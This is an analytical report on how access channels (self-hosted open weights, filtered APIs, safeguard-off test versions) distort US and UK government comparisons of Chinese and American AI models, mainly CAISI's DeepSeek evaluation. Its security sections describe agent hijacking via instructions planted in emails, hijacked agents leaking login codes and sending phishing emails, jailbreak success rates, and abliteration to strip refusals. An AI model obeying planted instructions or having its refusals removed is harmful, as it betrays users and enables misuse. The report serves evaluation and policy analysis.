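# Unequal access when governments compare foreign open-weight AI models with domestic frontier models

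## How governments get access to the models they compare

Since September 2025, the United States government has published several comparisons between AI models from Chinese developers and the leading American ones. British government testers published a similar comparison in July 2026. Testers give each model the same tasks and measure how many it solves, how often it refuses dangerous requests, or how easily an attacker can redirect it. The results inform claims about how far China trails the United States and whether a Chinese model is safe to use.

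The models are large language models, programs that produce text, computer code and commands to other software. Their behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that the developer sets during training. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and outsiders can use the model only through a service, usually an API (an interface for sending requests to a model that someone else runs).

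The split between open-weight and closed models nearly matches the split between Chinese and American ones, though nothing about a country forces its developers to choose either approach. Most Chinese labs publish their weights, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a report for a US congressional commission. By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The strongest American models are closed, but some others are open-weight, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, which American testers included in their 2025 evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Testers who compare the best Chinese model with the best American one can therefore nearly always run the Chinese model on their own servers, but must use the American model on someone else's.

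### The two institutes

The American comparisons come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its new name and purpose on 3 June 2025 (Commerce Department, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). According to the House Science Committee (2026), the tasks he gave it included serving as industry's main government contact for AI testing and leading evaluations of "U.S. and adversary AI systems".

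The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) gave CAISI a narrower order to study frontier models (the most capable of their time) from China and publish evaluations where appropriate. The full sentence, as quoted in *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, specifies tests of "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", which cover only political content. Comparing capabilities falls under Lutnick's wider list.

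CAISI gets access to unreleased and specially prepared models through voluntary agreements with five American companies. It announced the first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It announced the other three, with Google, Microsoft and xAI, on 5 May 2026. By then it had renegotiated the older agreements to fit the new administration's directives and completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

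CAISI is therefore both the American industry's point of contact in government and the examiner of that industry's foreign rivals. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (25 September 2025) describes a year of helping American developers secure their systems. Five days later, NIST published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which included a statement from Lutnick that "American AI dominates". This doesn't prove that the figures are biased, and CAISI discloses enough of its method for outsiders to check. But its work with American developers gives CAISI's staff some inside knowledge of their systems. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes daily contact with government testers during critical phases of the work. A tester who gets a strange result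 from a Chinese model may have only the public documentation to consult.

The office changed its name again in autumn 2026. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* explains that President Trump signed an executive order in September telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. This report still uses the older name because all the comparisons appeared under it. The current mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, keeps both roles, but the office's standing is less certain. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it has $10 million a year and no permanent head, it has stopped publishing its research, and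 its officials were recently asked to report informally to the White House.

Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a research organisation in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Founded in 2023, it is the much larger of the two and reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. American models are foreign to British testers too, and the institute depends on developers' goodwill to test them before release. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the institute its Mythos 5.1 model before the September 2026 release, a first for a major model, though the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the story, which TNW had not verified. Once a Chinese developer has published a model's weights, it can no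 longer withhold them from testers, because any government can download them.

### One task by four routes

Access channels are easiest to compare using a single task. ExploitBench, a public test that CAISI ran for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), gives a model a flawed build of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the patch that fixes the flaw. The model has at most 300 messages to build the most powerful attack it can from that flaw. Suppose a tester is ready to send the first message.

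If the tester hosts the model itself, the message never leaves servers the tester controls, and no outside company keeps a log of it. CAISI did this with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, by downloading the weights from Hugging Face and loading them onto cloud servers under its own control. The tester then knows exactly which file is running and can run the same file again in a year. The tester also controls the other settings, including how much text the model can take in, how long it may reason, how much randomness goes into its choice of words, and what standing instructions it receives. The message reaches the model unaltered, and the tester receives the whole output, including the reasoning that precedes the answer.

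With this control, the tester is also responsible for any mistakes in the set-up, which lower the model's score. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. The tester also has to choose which version of the model to run. CAISI ran a compressed version, which stores each weight in 8 bits instead of the original 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its users. To check its set-up, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two question-and-answer tests, one in science and one in mathematics. This check would catch a large error, but it is weaker evidence that the set-up is right for an attack that takes 300 messages to build, because a small fault then has far more chances to affect the result.

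When a tester sends the same message to a closed model through its developer's API, it goes to the developer's servers, where one filter may screen it before it reaches the model and another may screen the answer as it is generated. Such filters are designed to catch requests like one to attack a browser. If the exchange is cut off, the tester may not be able to tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked it. The developer decides which settings the tester can change, whether the model's reasoning is returned in full, as a summary or not at all, and exactly what runs under the model's name on a given day. It can also log the traffic and close an account that looks like an attacker's. Testing through the API also exposes the questions in a held-out benchmark, meaning one whose questions are unpublished, because each question sent ends up on the developer's machines.

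A third route is another company's API. Many firms offer paid access to open-weight models they host, and each host decides how far to compress the weights, how long a message to accept and whether to add filters. The tester loses the control that made the open weights attractive and has to rely on the host's description of the setup. CAISI used neither the Chinese developers' own APIs nor outside hosts for the GLM-5.2 assessment, and it warned that tests through them might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. Developers of closed models also license them to other companies' clouds. CAISI writes that it queried the OpenAI and Anthropic models "through cloud-based API services", which could mean the developers' own APIs or another company's cloud.

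The last route is a special version that the developer prepares for the tester. The ExploitBench message can then get through, because the developer has switched off the filters that would have stopped it. NIST says developers "frequently" supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. Anthropic gave government testers versions ranging from wholly unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with internal documents and the live scores of its filters. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI received prototypes of safeguards, "helpful-only" variants with certain guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that OpenAI uses as safety monitors. OpenAI also switched off account bans for the testers. A closed model still stays under its developer's control, and the tester largely has to trust the developer that the special version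 otherwise matches the product.

### Safeguards in the weights and around them

"Safeguards" covers two kinds of protection. Model-level safeguards are refusal behaviour that the developer has trained into the weights, so they come with any downloaded copy. System-level safeguards are filters and monitors that a provider runs around the model on its own servers, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for attempts to talk a model out of its refusals (jailbreaks). These don't come with the weights. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that a company that downloads GLM-5.2 has to supply its own monitoring, logging and policy enforcement.

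When a self-hosted model declines to answer on the tester's own machines, with no filter around it, the refusal comes from the model. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* applies this reasoning to the political censorship that CAISI found in DeepSeek's models: because the weights ran locally, the censorship appears to be part of the model rather than an outside filter.

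Safeguards built into a model come with its weights, but anyone who has the weights can remove them. One method, abliteration, finds the internal pattern that produces refusals and edits it out. CAISI did not test any models modified this way. It tried to get past refusals only by prompting, so it calls its results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse an open-weight model.

The distinction between filters and trained refusals also matters for special versions of American models. A developer can turn off the filters and leave the trained refusals in place, which is how CAISI ran the American models in the July 2026 capability tests. Or the developer can supply a helpful-only variant, which has also lost some of the refusals. Both are loosely called models "without safeguards", but they can score quite differently on a task like the browser attack.

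### Which channel is fair

The right access channel depends on the question being asked. A reader may want to know which model is the most capable at its best, which product is safer as sold, or which model adds more to what a malicious user can do. Officials and journalists easily shift from one of these questions to another.

When a government compares capabilities, a filter can make a closed model look weaker than it is by blocking an exploit the model could have built. For a fair comparison, the tester should use a special version of the closed model with the filters off. The tester should host the open-weight model itself, with the developer's recommended settings and a serious effort at elicitation (finding the prompts, tools and budgets that draw out a model's best work), or use the developer's own API if the developer runs the model better than the tester can. Trained refusals can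 still lower either model's score, so the tester should leave them in both models or remove them from both.

A buyer who wants the safer product needs the models compared with their filters on, because the filters are part of what the buyer pays for. For an American closed model, that means testing the ordinary public service. A Chinese open-weight model such as Z.ai's is available as several products: Z.ai's own service with whatever filters Z.ai runs, the same weights at an outside host, and the bare weights on the buyer's machines. CAISI tested the bare weights in its July 2026 safeguard tests, with the stated aim of matching how a self-hosting customer would run them. That is a sound choice for a bank with its own servers, but it doesn't measure the safety of Z.ai's service. If Z.ai runs any effective filters, a reader who takes the result as a verdict on that service will probably think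 it less protected than it is.

Giving testers equal access to both models would misrepresent the risk of misuse, because malicious users don't have equal access. They reach a closed model through its public service, which has filters and monitoring and can ban them, but they can download an open-weight model and remove its refusals in private. A closed model's provider can also cut off all users, as happened with Anthropic's Mythos in June 2026. SecureWorld's *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding* contrasts this with GLM-5.2, which people can use without a vendor's involvement or a usage log. A fair test of misuse would therefore use the closed model with all its public safeguards and the open-weight model with its refusals removed. Testers with special access can overstate the danger from the closed model, and OpenAI notes that UK AISI worked with resources that real attackers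 would not have. Testers also have to measure how much each model adds to what attackers could already do with older models and ordinary tools. The model with the lower capability score may well add more.

### The formula for the measured gap

Once the question is settled, the distortion takes a simple form. Call the score that a model would get through the fair channel its true score. The score that the tester records is the true score plus an access effect, the part that comes from the channel and not from the model. The effect is negative when a filter or a faulty setting costs the model points. Subtracting the foreign model's recorded score from the domestic model's gives:

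**measured gap = true gap + (access effect on the domestic model − access effect on the foreign model)**

Suppose, as an invented example, that at their best a domestic model would solve 70 of 100 hacking tasks and a foreign model 60, a true gap of 10. The tester reaches the domestic model through its public API, where filters block 6 tasks that it would have solved, and hosts the foreign model with a slightly wrong setting, which makes it fail 2 that it would have solved. The scores are 64 and 58, a gap of 6. If the domestic developer then supplies a special version without filters, and nobody notices the wrong setting, the scores become 70 and 58. The measured gap doubles to 12, although neither model's ability has changed. If domestic scores have been rising by 2 points a month, and both models came out on the same day, the foreign model's measured lag is three months in the first test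 and six in the second.

Access distorts the measured gap between two models only when it affects their scores by different amounts. If the same clumsy set-up lowers both scores by 5 points, the gap is still correct. Setting up only one of the models carefully can turn an understated gap into an overstated one, as it does in the example. The distortion also varies between tests, so a reader cannot correct for it by subtracting the same number from every result. A filter against hacking requests may lower a model's score by many points on ExploitBench and not at all on a mathematics contest.

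The effect is also easier to check for open-weight models than for closed ones. Outsiders with enough computing power can run the same weights through two channels and compare the scores without the developer's permission. For a closed model, they can do this only if the developer provides the second channel.

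## The 2025 DeepSeek evaluation: capability and cost

CAISI published the first of these comparisons, an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on 30 September 2025. DeepSeek's R1 had attracted attention that January by performing well for what seemed a small training budget. CAISI compared R1 and two later DeepSeek models, R1-0528 and V3.1, with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Anyone can download gpt-oss and the three DeepSeek models, while the other three are closed.

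CAISI tested the models on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST. Some were public, and CAISI built others privately with universities and federal agencies. Thirteen measured performance, and the rest covered topics such as security and political bias. The main findings on capability and cost come from NIST's release. The individual scores on eight performance benchmarks come from a table that CAISI published in December 2025 with its evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking.

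### How CAISI reached each model

NIST did not say in its release how CAISI accessed any of the seven models. TechRepublic reported that CAISI ran them from local weights instead of using the vendors' APIs. That is plausible for the DeepSeek models, but it can hardly be true of the three closed ones. In its later GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI said it hosted only the Chinese models itself and used cloud APIs for OpenAI's and Anthropic's. It probably did the same in 2025, though the later assessment doesn't prove it.

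How CAISI accessed gpt-oss is harder to infer. TechRepublic's account implies that CAISI hosted it, but the 2026 description sorts models by developer, which suggests that CAISI used an API even though the weights were public. CAISI's table also lists only "gpt-oss", although OpenAI released two sizes, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. CAISI presumably used the larger one, since it was comparing leading models.

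The route matters because gpt-oss was easy to run badly. OpenAI trained it to reason at low, medium or high effort, and the user chooses the level in the standing instructions, according to OpenAI documentation quoted in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the technical report for a different model, describes an attempt to test the larger gpt-oss at high effort through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. The answers were so short that the testers concluded the model was running at a lower effort. They switched to the host TogetherAI and confirmed that it was using the high setting.

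Hosting gpt-oss on one's own servers was also difficult. Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, recall that the model was plagued by implementation problems at its release, partly because of its unusual low-precision number format and complicated tool use. Such problems would most likely lower its scores, so if CAISI missed one, gpt-oss would look weaker than it is and DeepSeek's models would look stronger by comparison.

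NIST does not state whether the developers of the closed models had switched off their filters for the hacking tests. If the filters were on, the American lead in hacking may be larger than published.

### The capability scores

NIST's main finding is that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved "over 20% more tasks".

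That percentage is a ratio, which is easy to misread as a gap in percentage points. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix reported faults in real software projects, Opus 4 scored 66.7% and V3.1 scored 54.8%. The difference is 11.9 points, but 66.7 divided by 54.8 is 1.22, so Opus 4 solved 22% more tasks. The same calculation gives 82% more on CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on publicly catalogued software flaws, and 84% more on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gives a consistent range of 20% to 80% more problems solved, and iHLS also reports "up to 80%".

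The table below compares V3.1 with the best closed American model on each benchmark, and then with gpt-oss. Scores are percentages, and leads are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Best closed American model | gpt-oss | V3.1 | Closed model's lead over V3.1 | gpt-oss's lead over V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 66.7 (Opus 4) | 42.2 | 36.7 | +30.0 | +5.5 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 (GPT-5) | 49.5 | 40.0 | +33.5 | +9.5 |
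| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 66.7 (Opus 4) | 42.6 | 54.8 | +11.9 | −12.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 90.2 (Opus 4) | 85.5 | 89.0 | +1.2 | −3.5 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 (GPT-5) | 77.7 | 82.2 | +5.5 | −4.5 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 86.9 (GPT-5) | 71.2 | 79.3 | +7.6 | −8.1 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 (GPT-5) | 82.3 | 86.2 | +5.6 | −3.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 (GPT-5) | 72.9 | 77.6 | +14.3 | −4.7 |

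The best closed model leads V3.1 on all eight benchmarks, but it is not the same model each time. Opus 4 scores below V3.1 on GPQA and both mathematics tests. GPT-5 scores higher than V3.1 on every benchmark, but by only 8.2 points on SWE-Bench Verified.

Some of the lead could come from a fault in the way CAISI ran V3.1. Lambert and Brand compared CAISI's scores with the ones DeepSeek had published. The two sets agreed within the usual margin of error on three tests of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. A badly loaded model would probably have lost points on those tests, so CAISI's copy seems to have been working properly. On SWE-Bench Verified, however, CAISI's score was far lower than DeepSeek's. Lambert and Brand blame a weak harness, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds the results back to it, and conclude that CAISI understated DeepSeek's capability.

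They are probably right about V3.1's score, but that doesn't mean the gap between the models is wrong. CAISI acknowledged in May 2026 that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', which it attributed to differences in instructions, harness and token budget. If the harness lowered both models' scores equally, Opus 4's 11.9-point lead is still correct. To erase the lead, it would have to have lowered V3.1's score by about 12 points more than Opus 4's. That is possible, because a model can be much better with the tools it trained on than with unfamiliar ones, but nobody has shown that it happened here. Besides, a poor harness is a failure of elicitation, and a tester can make that mistake with either kind of access.

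The hacking leads are much harder to attribute to a fault in CAISI's set-up. If V3.1 were actually as good as Opus 4 on CVE-Bench, the fault would have to have lowered its score from 66.7 points to 36.7, a 45% drop, while barely affecting its science and general-knowledge scores.

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford, who makes uncensored open models, objects more broadly that outsiders cannot reproduce the private benchmarks and that CAISI left out other open models such as Meta's Llama. The first complaint is fair for the private tests, but SWE-Bench Verified, GPQA and both mathematics tests are public. In the second, he overlooks gpt-oss, which CAISI did evaluate and which complicates the American lead more than anything in his essay.

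### What gpt-oss adds to the comparison

The lead mostly disappears when the American model is gpt-oss, which is also open-weight. It falls from 30 points to 5.5 on CVE-Bench and from 33.5 to 9.5 on Cybench. V3.1 is ahead by 12.2 points on SWE-Bench Verified and beats gpt-oss on all five tests of knowledge and mathematics.

Some of these differences are tiny. The 4.7 points on OTIS-AIME are about one and a half problems out of 30, and the 3.9 points on SMT are roughly two out of 58. The SWE-Bench Verified result is more reliable because the difference is about 60 problems out of the 489 in CAISI's version of the test.

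It would be tempting to conclude that the American lead came mostly from the difference in access. The arithmetic doesn't support this. Take CVE-Bench, where the lead shrinks by 24.5 points when gpt-oss replaces Opus 4:

**(66.7 − 36.7) − (42.2 − 36.7) = 66.7 − 42.2 = 24.5**

Because V3.1's score cancels out, the 24.5 points are Opus 4's lead over gpt-oss and can't show how CAISI's access to V3.1 affected the result. That lead combines the difference in ability between the two American models with any difference in access, and the scores alone aren't enough to separate the two.

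The difference in ability is probably large. V3.1 has 671 billion parameters, according to *AD-CARE* (2026), a medical paper that used it as a baseline, and is more than five times the size of the larger gpt-oss. OpenAI designed gpt-oss to be cheap to run and kept its most capable model, GPT-5, closed. Willison (2025) quotes the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which in August 2025 judged the larger gpt-oss the most intelligent American open-weight model and said it could run on a single H100, a type of data-centre chip. The firm ranked it below R1-0528 but noted that it was much smaller. The table therefore supports the narrower claim that in autumn 2025 the best model an American company let people download was weaker than DeepSeek's on most tests. For someone who needs to run a model on their own machines, that may matter more than GPT-5's score.

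The comparison does help with the hacking results. OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, the model card, confirms that the weights come without the system-level safeguards of OpenAI's API, which could have distorted the results. If CAISI or its host added none, gpt-oss and V3.1 were both tested without filters, and the far smaller American model still scored higher on both hacking tests. The margins are modest and CAISI's table has no error bars, but this is some evidence that American models were better at hacking in 2025 for reasons unrelated to who ran the servers.

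CAISI could have measured the access effect directly by running gpt-oss or V3.1 on its own servers and then through an API.

### Why DeepSeek came out as more expensive

NIST also announced that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models". This finding is based on a comparison of just two models. An American model, which TechRepublic identifies as GPT-5-mini, cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for a similar level of performance across the 13 benchmarks. V3.1 therefore cost about 54% more (1 / 0.65 ≈ 1.54). MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* mistakenly reports that DeepSeek cost 35% more.

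Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word. A model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it needs many tokens to finish a task, so CAISI compared the cost of whole tasks. SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* argues for the same measure. Hartford objects that CAISI gave no method for its claim that DeepSeek costs more "per token", but CAISI's claim was about the cost per task.

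The result of a cost comparison depends largely on the reference model. CAISI matched V3.1 with a smaller American model of similar ability, as a buyer looking for value would. Against a flagship, the result can be very different. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) reports that output costing $25 on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 cost about 28 cents on DeepSeek's later V4 Flash, which nearly matched Opus 4.8 on coding tests. Both kinds of comparison can be accurate, but a single pair of models cannot support a headline about "comparable U.S. models" in general.

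Differences in access also complicate the cost comparison. OpenAI sets a price for GPT-5-mini, but V3.1 has no single price because anyone can download its weights. People who run it themselves pay for chips and electricity, and their cost per task depends on how busy they keep the chips. People who use it through an API pay whatever their host charges. TechRepublic's account implies that CAISI used DeepSeek's list prices, and CAISI explicitly used developers' prices in its 2026 cost comparison. If so, the cost figure for V3.1 applies the prices of DeepSeek's service to work that the service didn't do.

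A Princeton University leaderboard of AI agents illustrates how much the cost of a run can depend on the price chosen. Its page *DeepSeek R1 (January 2025)* lists the model at $3 per million input tokens and $7 per million output tokens. One run on GAIA, a test of everyday assistant tasks, scored 30.30% and cost $73.19. An earlier copy of the page, *DeepSeek R1*, lists prices of $0.20 and $0.80, and a run with the same agent and score cost $5.47.

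Both bills fit a single run of about 20.3 million input tokens and 1.8 million output tokens, so the leaderboard appears to have simply recalculated the cost at a new price. *DeepSeek R1 (May 2025)* lists the updated version at 55 cents per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, which would bring the cost of the same run to about $15. The highest of these bills is more than 13 times the lowest. A 35% lower price for V3.1 would have eliminated GPT-5-mini's cost advantage in CAISI's comparison.

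How V3.1 was hosted may also have affected its cost. TechRepublic reports that the model had a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of 64,000 tokens and took 1.7 seconds to respond, against 1.2 seconds for the leading American models. It says these limits led to extra passes, which offset much of DeepSeek's price advantage. But response time depends heavily on the hardware, and a host can set a shorter window than the weights allow. Daily Security Review attributes the limits to the "tested deployments". If they came from CAISI's set-up or from one particular host, part of the extra cost was an access effect that a buyer with a better host would have avoided. Neither account gives enough detail to work out how large that part was.

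### The opposite result in May 2026

CAISI compared costs again when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, and this time the DeepSeek model was usually cheaper. CAISI excluded every American model that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. The two models scored similarly on CAISI's combined scale, with 800 for V4 Pro and 749 for GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, and across all seven its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

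This wasn't because DeepSeek had built a smaller model. V4 Pro has 1,600 billion parameters and uses 49 billion of them at a time, while R1 has 671 billion and uses 37 billion, according to *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026). The reversal shows how quickly such a finding goes out of date, but not that the 2025 finding was wrong, because both sides had new models with new prices by then. Later that summer, OpenAI cut the price of another small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80% three weeks after launching it, according to Axios.

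The 2026 evaluation gives more detail on CAISI's costing method. CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented chips but calculated its cost using DeepSeek's prices. Per million tokens, these were $1.74 for new input, $0.0145 for cached input and $3.48 for output, compared with $0.75, $0.075 and $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro therefore cost more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for new input but about a fifth as much for cached input.

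Caching greatly affects the cost of running agents, because they send their whole history back to the model at every step. In a hypothetical task where both models use 1 million input tokens and 20,000 output tokens, V4 Pro costs $1.81 and GPT-5.4 mini costs 84 cents if nothing is cached. If 95% of the input comes from the cache, V4 Pro costs about 17 cents and GPT-5.4 mini about 20 cents. The discount applies only to DeepSeek's own service. People who run the weights on their own servers can also build a cache, but their savings depend on their hardware. CAISI gives no rule for deciding which of V4 Pro's tokens would have counted as cached.

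CAISI compared costs only on tasks that both models solved. This keeps a model from looking cheap because it gives up quickly on hard problems, but it also leaves out the cost of long failed attempts, which a buyer still pays for. The comparison covered seven of the nine benchmarks in that evaluation. CAISI dropped PortBench, its private software test, because the cost method couldn't handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, because of technical trouble with GPT-5.4 mini's run.

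### Lutnick's statement and the report's caveats

Lutnick expressed no such reservations about the 2025 results. He claimed that American AI dominates and that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind", and said this weakness showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

CAISI was far more guarded in its own report. In passages quoted by MeriTalk, it wrote that including models in the report did not "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general". It added that the measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" and presented the findings as preliminary. Some of this is routine wording for a standards agency, which has to avoid seeming to endorse products, but it still contradicts the minister's reading quite directly.

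The scores fall between the two. "Trailing far behind" fits V3.1's results in hacking, where the best closed models solved over 80% more tasks, but not in general knowledge, where V3.1 was 1.2 points behind on MMLU-Pro. "American AI" in Lutnick's sentence can only mean the closed models, because the only downloadable American model in CAISI's table lost to V3.1 on six of the eight tests. His word "dangerous" draws on CAISI's security tests and has little to do with these scores. In the security tests, DeepSeek's models followed hijackers' instructions and answered malicious requests far more often than the American models did.

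## The 2025 DeepSeek evaluation: security and political bias

CAISI also measured how easily an outsider could take over an agent (a model that uses tools such as email on a person's behalf), how often a model answered malicious requests when jailbroken, and how often it repeated the Chinese government's account of political matters. DeepSeek's models did worse than the American ones on all three.

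A filter that lowers a closed model's capability score in a hacking test improves its result in a test of refusals. If CAISI left the American developers' filters on, it overstated how well the American models resist misuse without them.

The table gives the main published rates. The jailbreak figures come from NIST, the phishing figures from Daily Security Review, and the others from TechRepublic.

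| Test | DeepSeek model | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tried to send out two-factor login codes | 37% (R1) | 4% |
| Agent sent phishing emails | 48% (V3.1) | 0% (leading model only) |
| Model answered malicious requests under a jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Model repeated state narratives in English | 5% (V3.1) | 2–3% |
| Model repeated state narratives in Chinese | 12% (V3.1) | 2–3% |

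### Agent hijacking

CAISI defines a hijacking attack as one in which the attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, a website or a code repository. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the morning's email, and one message might contain an instruction to forward the user's login codes. If the agent obeys, the attacker gets the codes. In earlier experiments, CAISI used AgentDojo, a testing framework from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack chat and a bank. The DeepSeek tests also took place in simulation, where hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

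Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model in the tests, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow the attacker's instructions. NIST did not publish the rates behind this ratio, which could be 12% and 1% or 96% and 8%. The results for individual attacks are more informative. R1 tried to send out login codes in more than a third of tests, and V3.1 sent phishing emails in nearly half. Either model would be a poor choice to handle a company's email without further protection.

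A lack of filters probably explains little of this gap. Planted instructions to send an email or download a file look much like ordinary work, so a filter that screens for dangerous subjects would catch few of them. Some products have defences against hijacking. OpenAI says CAISI found two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent that at first seemed useless to attackers because of the product's other protections. CAISI got past those protections by combining the flaws with a hijacking attack. But such defences belong to the finished product, and CAISI most likely ran GPT-5 and Opus 4 without them, as agents in its own simulation.

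Later evidence also suggests that training matters more than filters. In 2026, CAISI tried public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2 running without added filters, and none succeeded. The weights alone can therefore provide considerable resistance, which DeepSeek's 2025 models lacked.

American developers may have been ahead partly because CAISI was telling them about weaknesses like the ones in ChatGPT Agent. Any lead gained this way is a real advantage for a buyer. This help would distort the comparison only if the attacks in the test closely resembled ones that CAISI had already shared with the American companies.

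### Jailbreaking

The jailbreak result has the widest gap of the three, at 86 percentage points, but it doesn't show how DeepSeek's models respond to malicious requests made without a jailbreak. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, a safety study from March 2025, found that the models resisted direct harmful requests well but were easily jailbroken.

Other researchers had found this weakness before CAISI did. Fortune (2025) reported in February that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tried 50 jailbreak prompts on R1, and all 50 worked. OpenAI's o1-preview gave harmful answers 26% of the time. Because o1-preview was a closed model, it is again unclear how much of the difference came from filters.

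Filters are much more likely to matter here than in hijacking, because they are designed to catch overtly malicious requests. If the American models were as weak as R1-0528 without filters, the filters would have had to stop about 91% of harmful answers (86 of every 94) to bring the rate down from 94% to 8%. That would take very effective filters, but the published results can't rule it out.

The jailbreak rate for gpt-oss would be a useful comparison because its weights come without OpenAI's filters. NIST's release does not give that rate or say which American models went into the 8% average. But it refers to "U.S. reference models" for the jailbreak result and "U.S. frontier models" for hijacking, which may mean NIST averaged different groups.

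If gpt-oss was part of the 8% jailbreak average, it answered at most about 32% of the requests, roughly a third of R1-0528's rate. That limit is for a simple average of four models, with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4 refusing every request. With fewer models in the average, the limit would be lower. TechRepublic reports a range of 5 to 12% for the American models. If those are individual models' rates and gpt-oss was among them, it answered 12% at most. But the range might instead cover different kinds of request. TechRepublic's range for DeepSeek, 95 to 100%, doesn't include NIST's 94% for R1-0528, so the two sources may be describing different breakdowns.

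A rate that low would show that an American developer had trained strong refusals into weights that anyone can download, so DeepSeek's 94% would reflect weak training as well as missing filters. The rate still wouldn't show how much filters helped GPT-5 or Opus 4. However, if CAISI reached gpt-oss through an API, the host might have added its own filters.

If CAISI left gpt-oss out of the average, gpt-oss's rate could be much higher. Hartford calls the larger version "hilariously easy to jailbreak", though he gives no figures. But in the security company F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), the same model scored 86.27 for resistance to attack, close to the 88.62 of Anthropic's closed Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is mild evidence against Hartford's view, but F5 may have used different attacks from CAISI's, or a host with filters.

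DeepSeek published its own jailbreak test in *DeepSeek-R1*, its 2025 technical paper on the model. The company collected 2,232 jailbreaking instructions and combined them at random with questions from its safety tests. With the filters that DeepSeek calls its "risk control system", R1 rejected 79.8% of requests overall, compared with 87.3% for OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek argues that open models are more vulnerable to jailbreaks because copies that people run themselves lack such a system.

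If those rates carry over to jailbroken requests, R1 answered at most about 20% of them with its filters on. That is far below the 94% that CAISI recorded for R1-0528, and only 7.5 points separate R1 from o1 in DeepSeek's test. The two tests used different questions, jailbreaks and versions of the model, so the difference between their results doesn't measure the effect of the filters. DeepSeek also had an interest in a good result. Still, given its figures, a comparison between DeepSeek's own service and OpenAI's would quite likely have produced a much smaller gap than 86 points.

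### The dispute over bare weights

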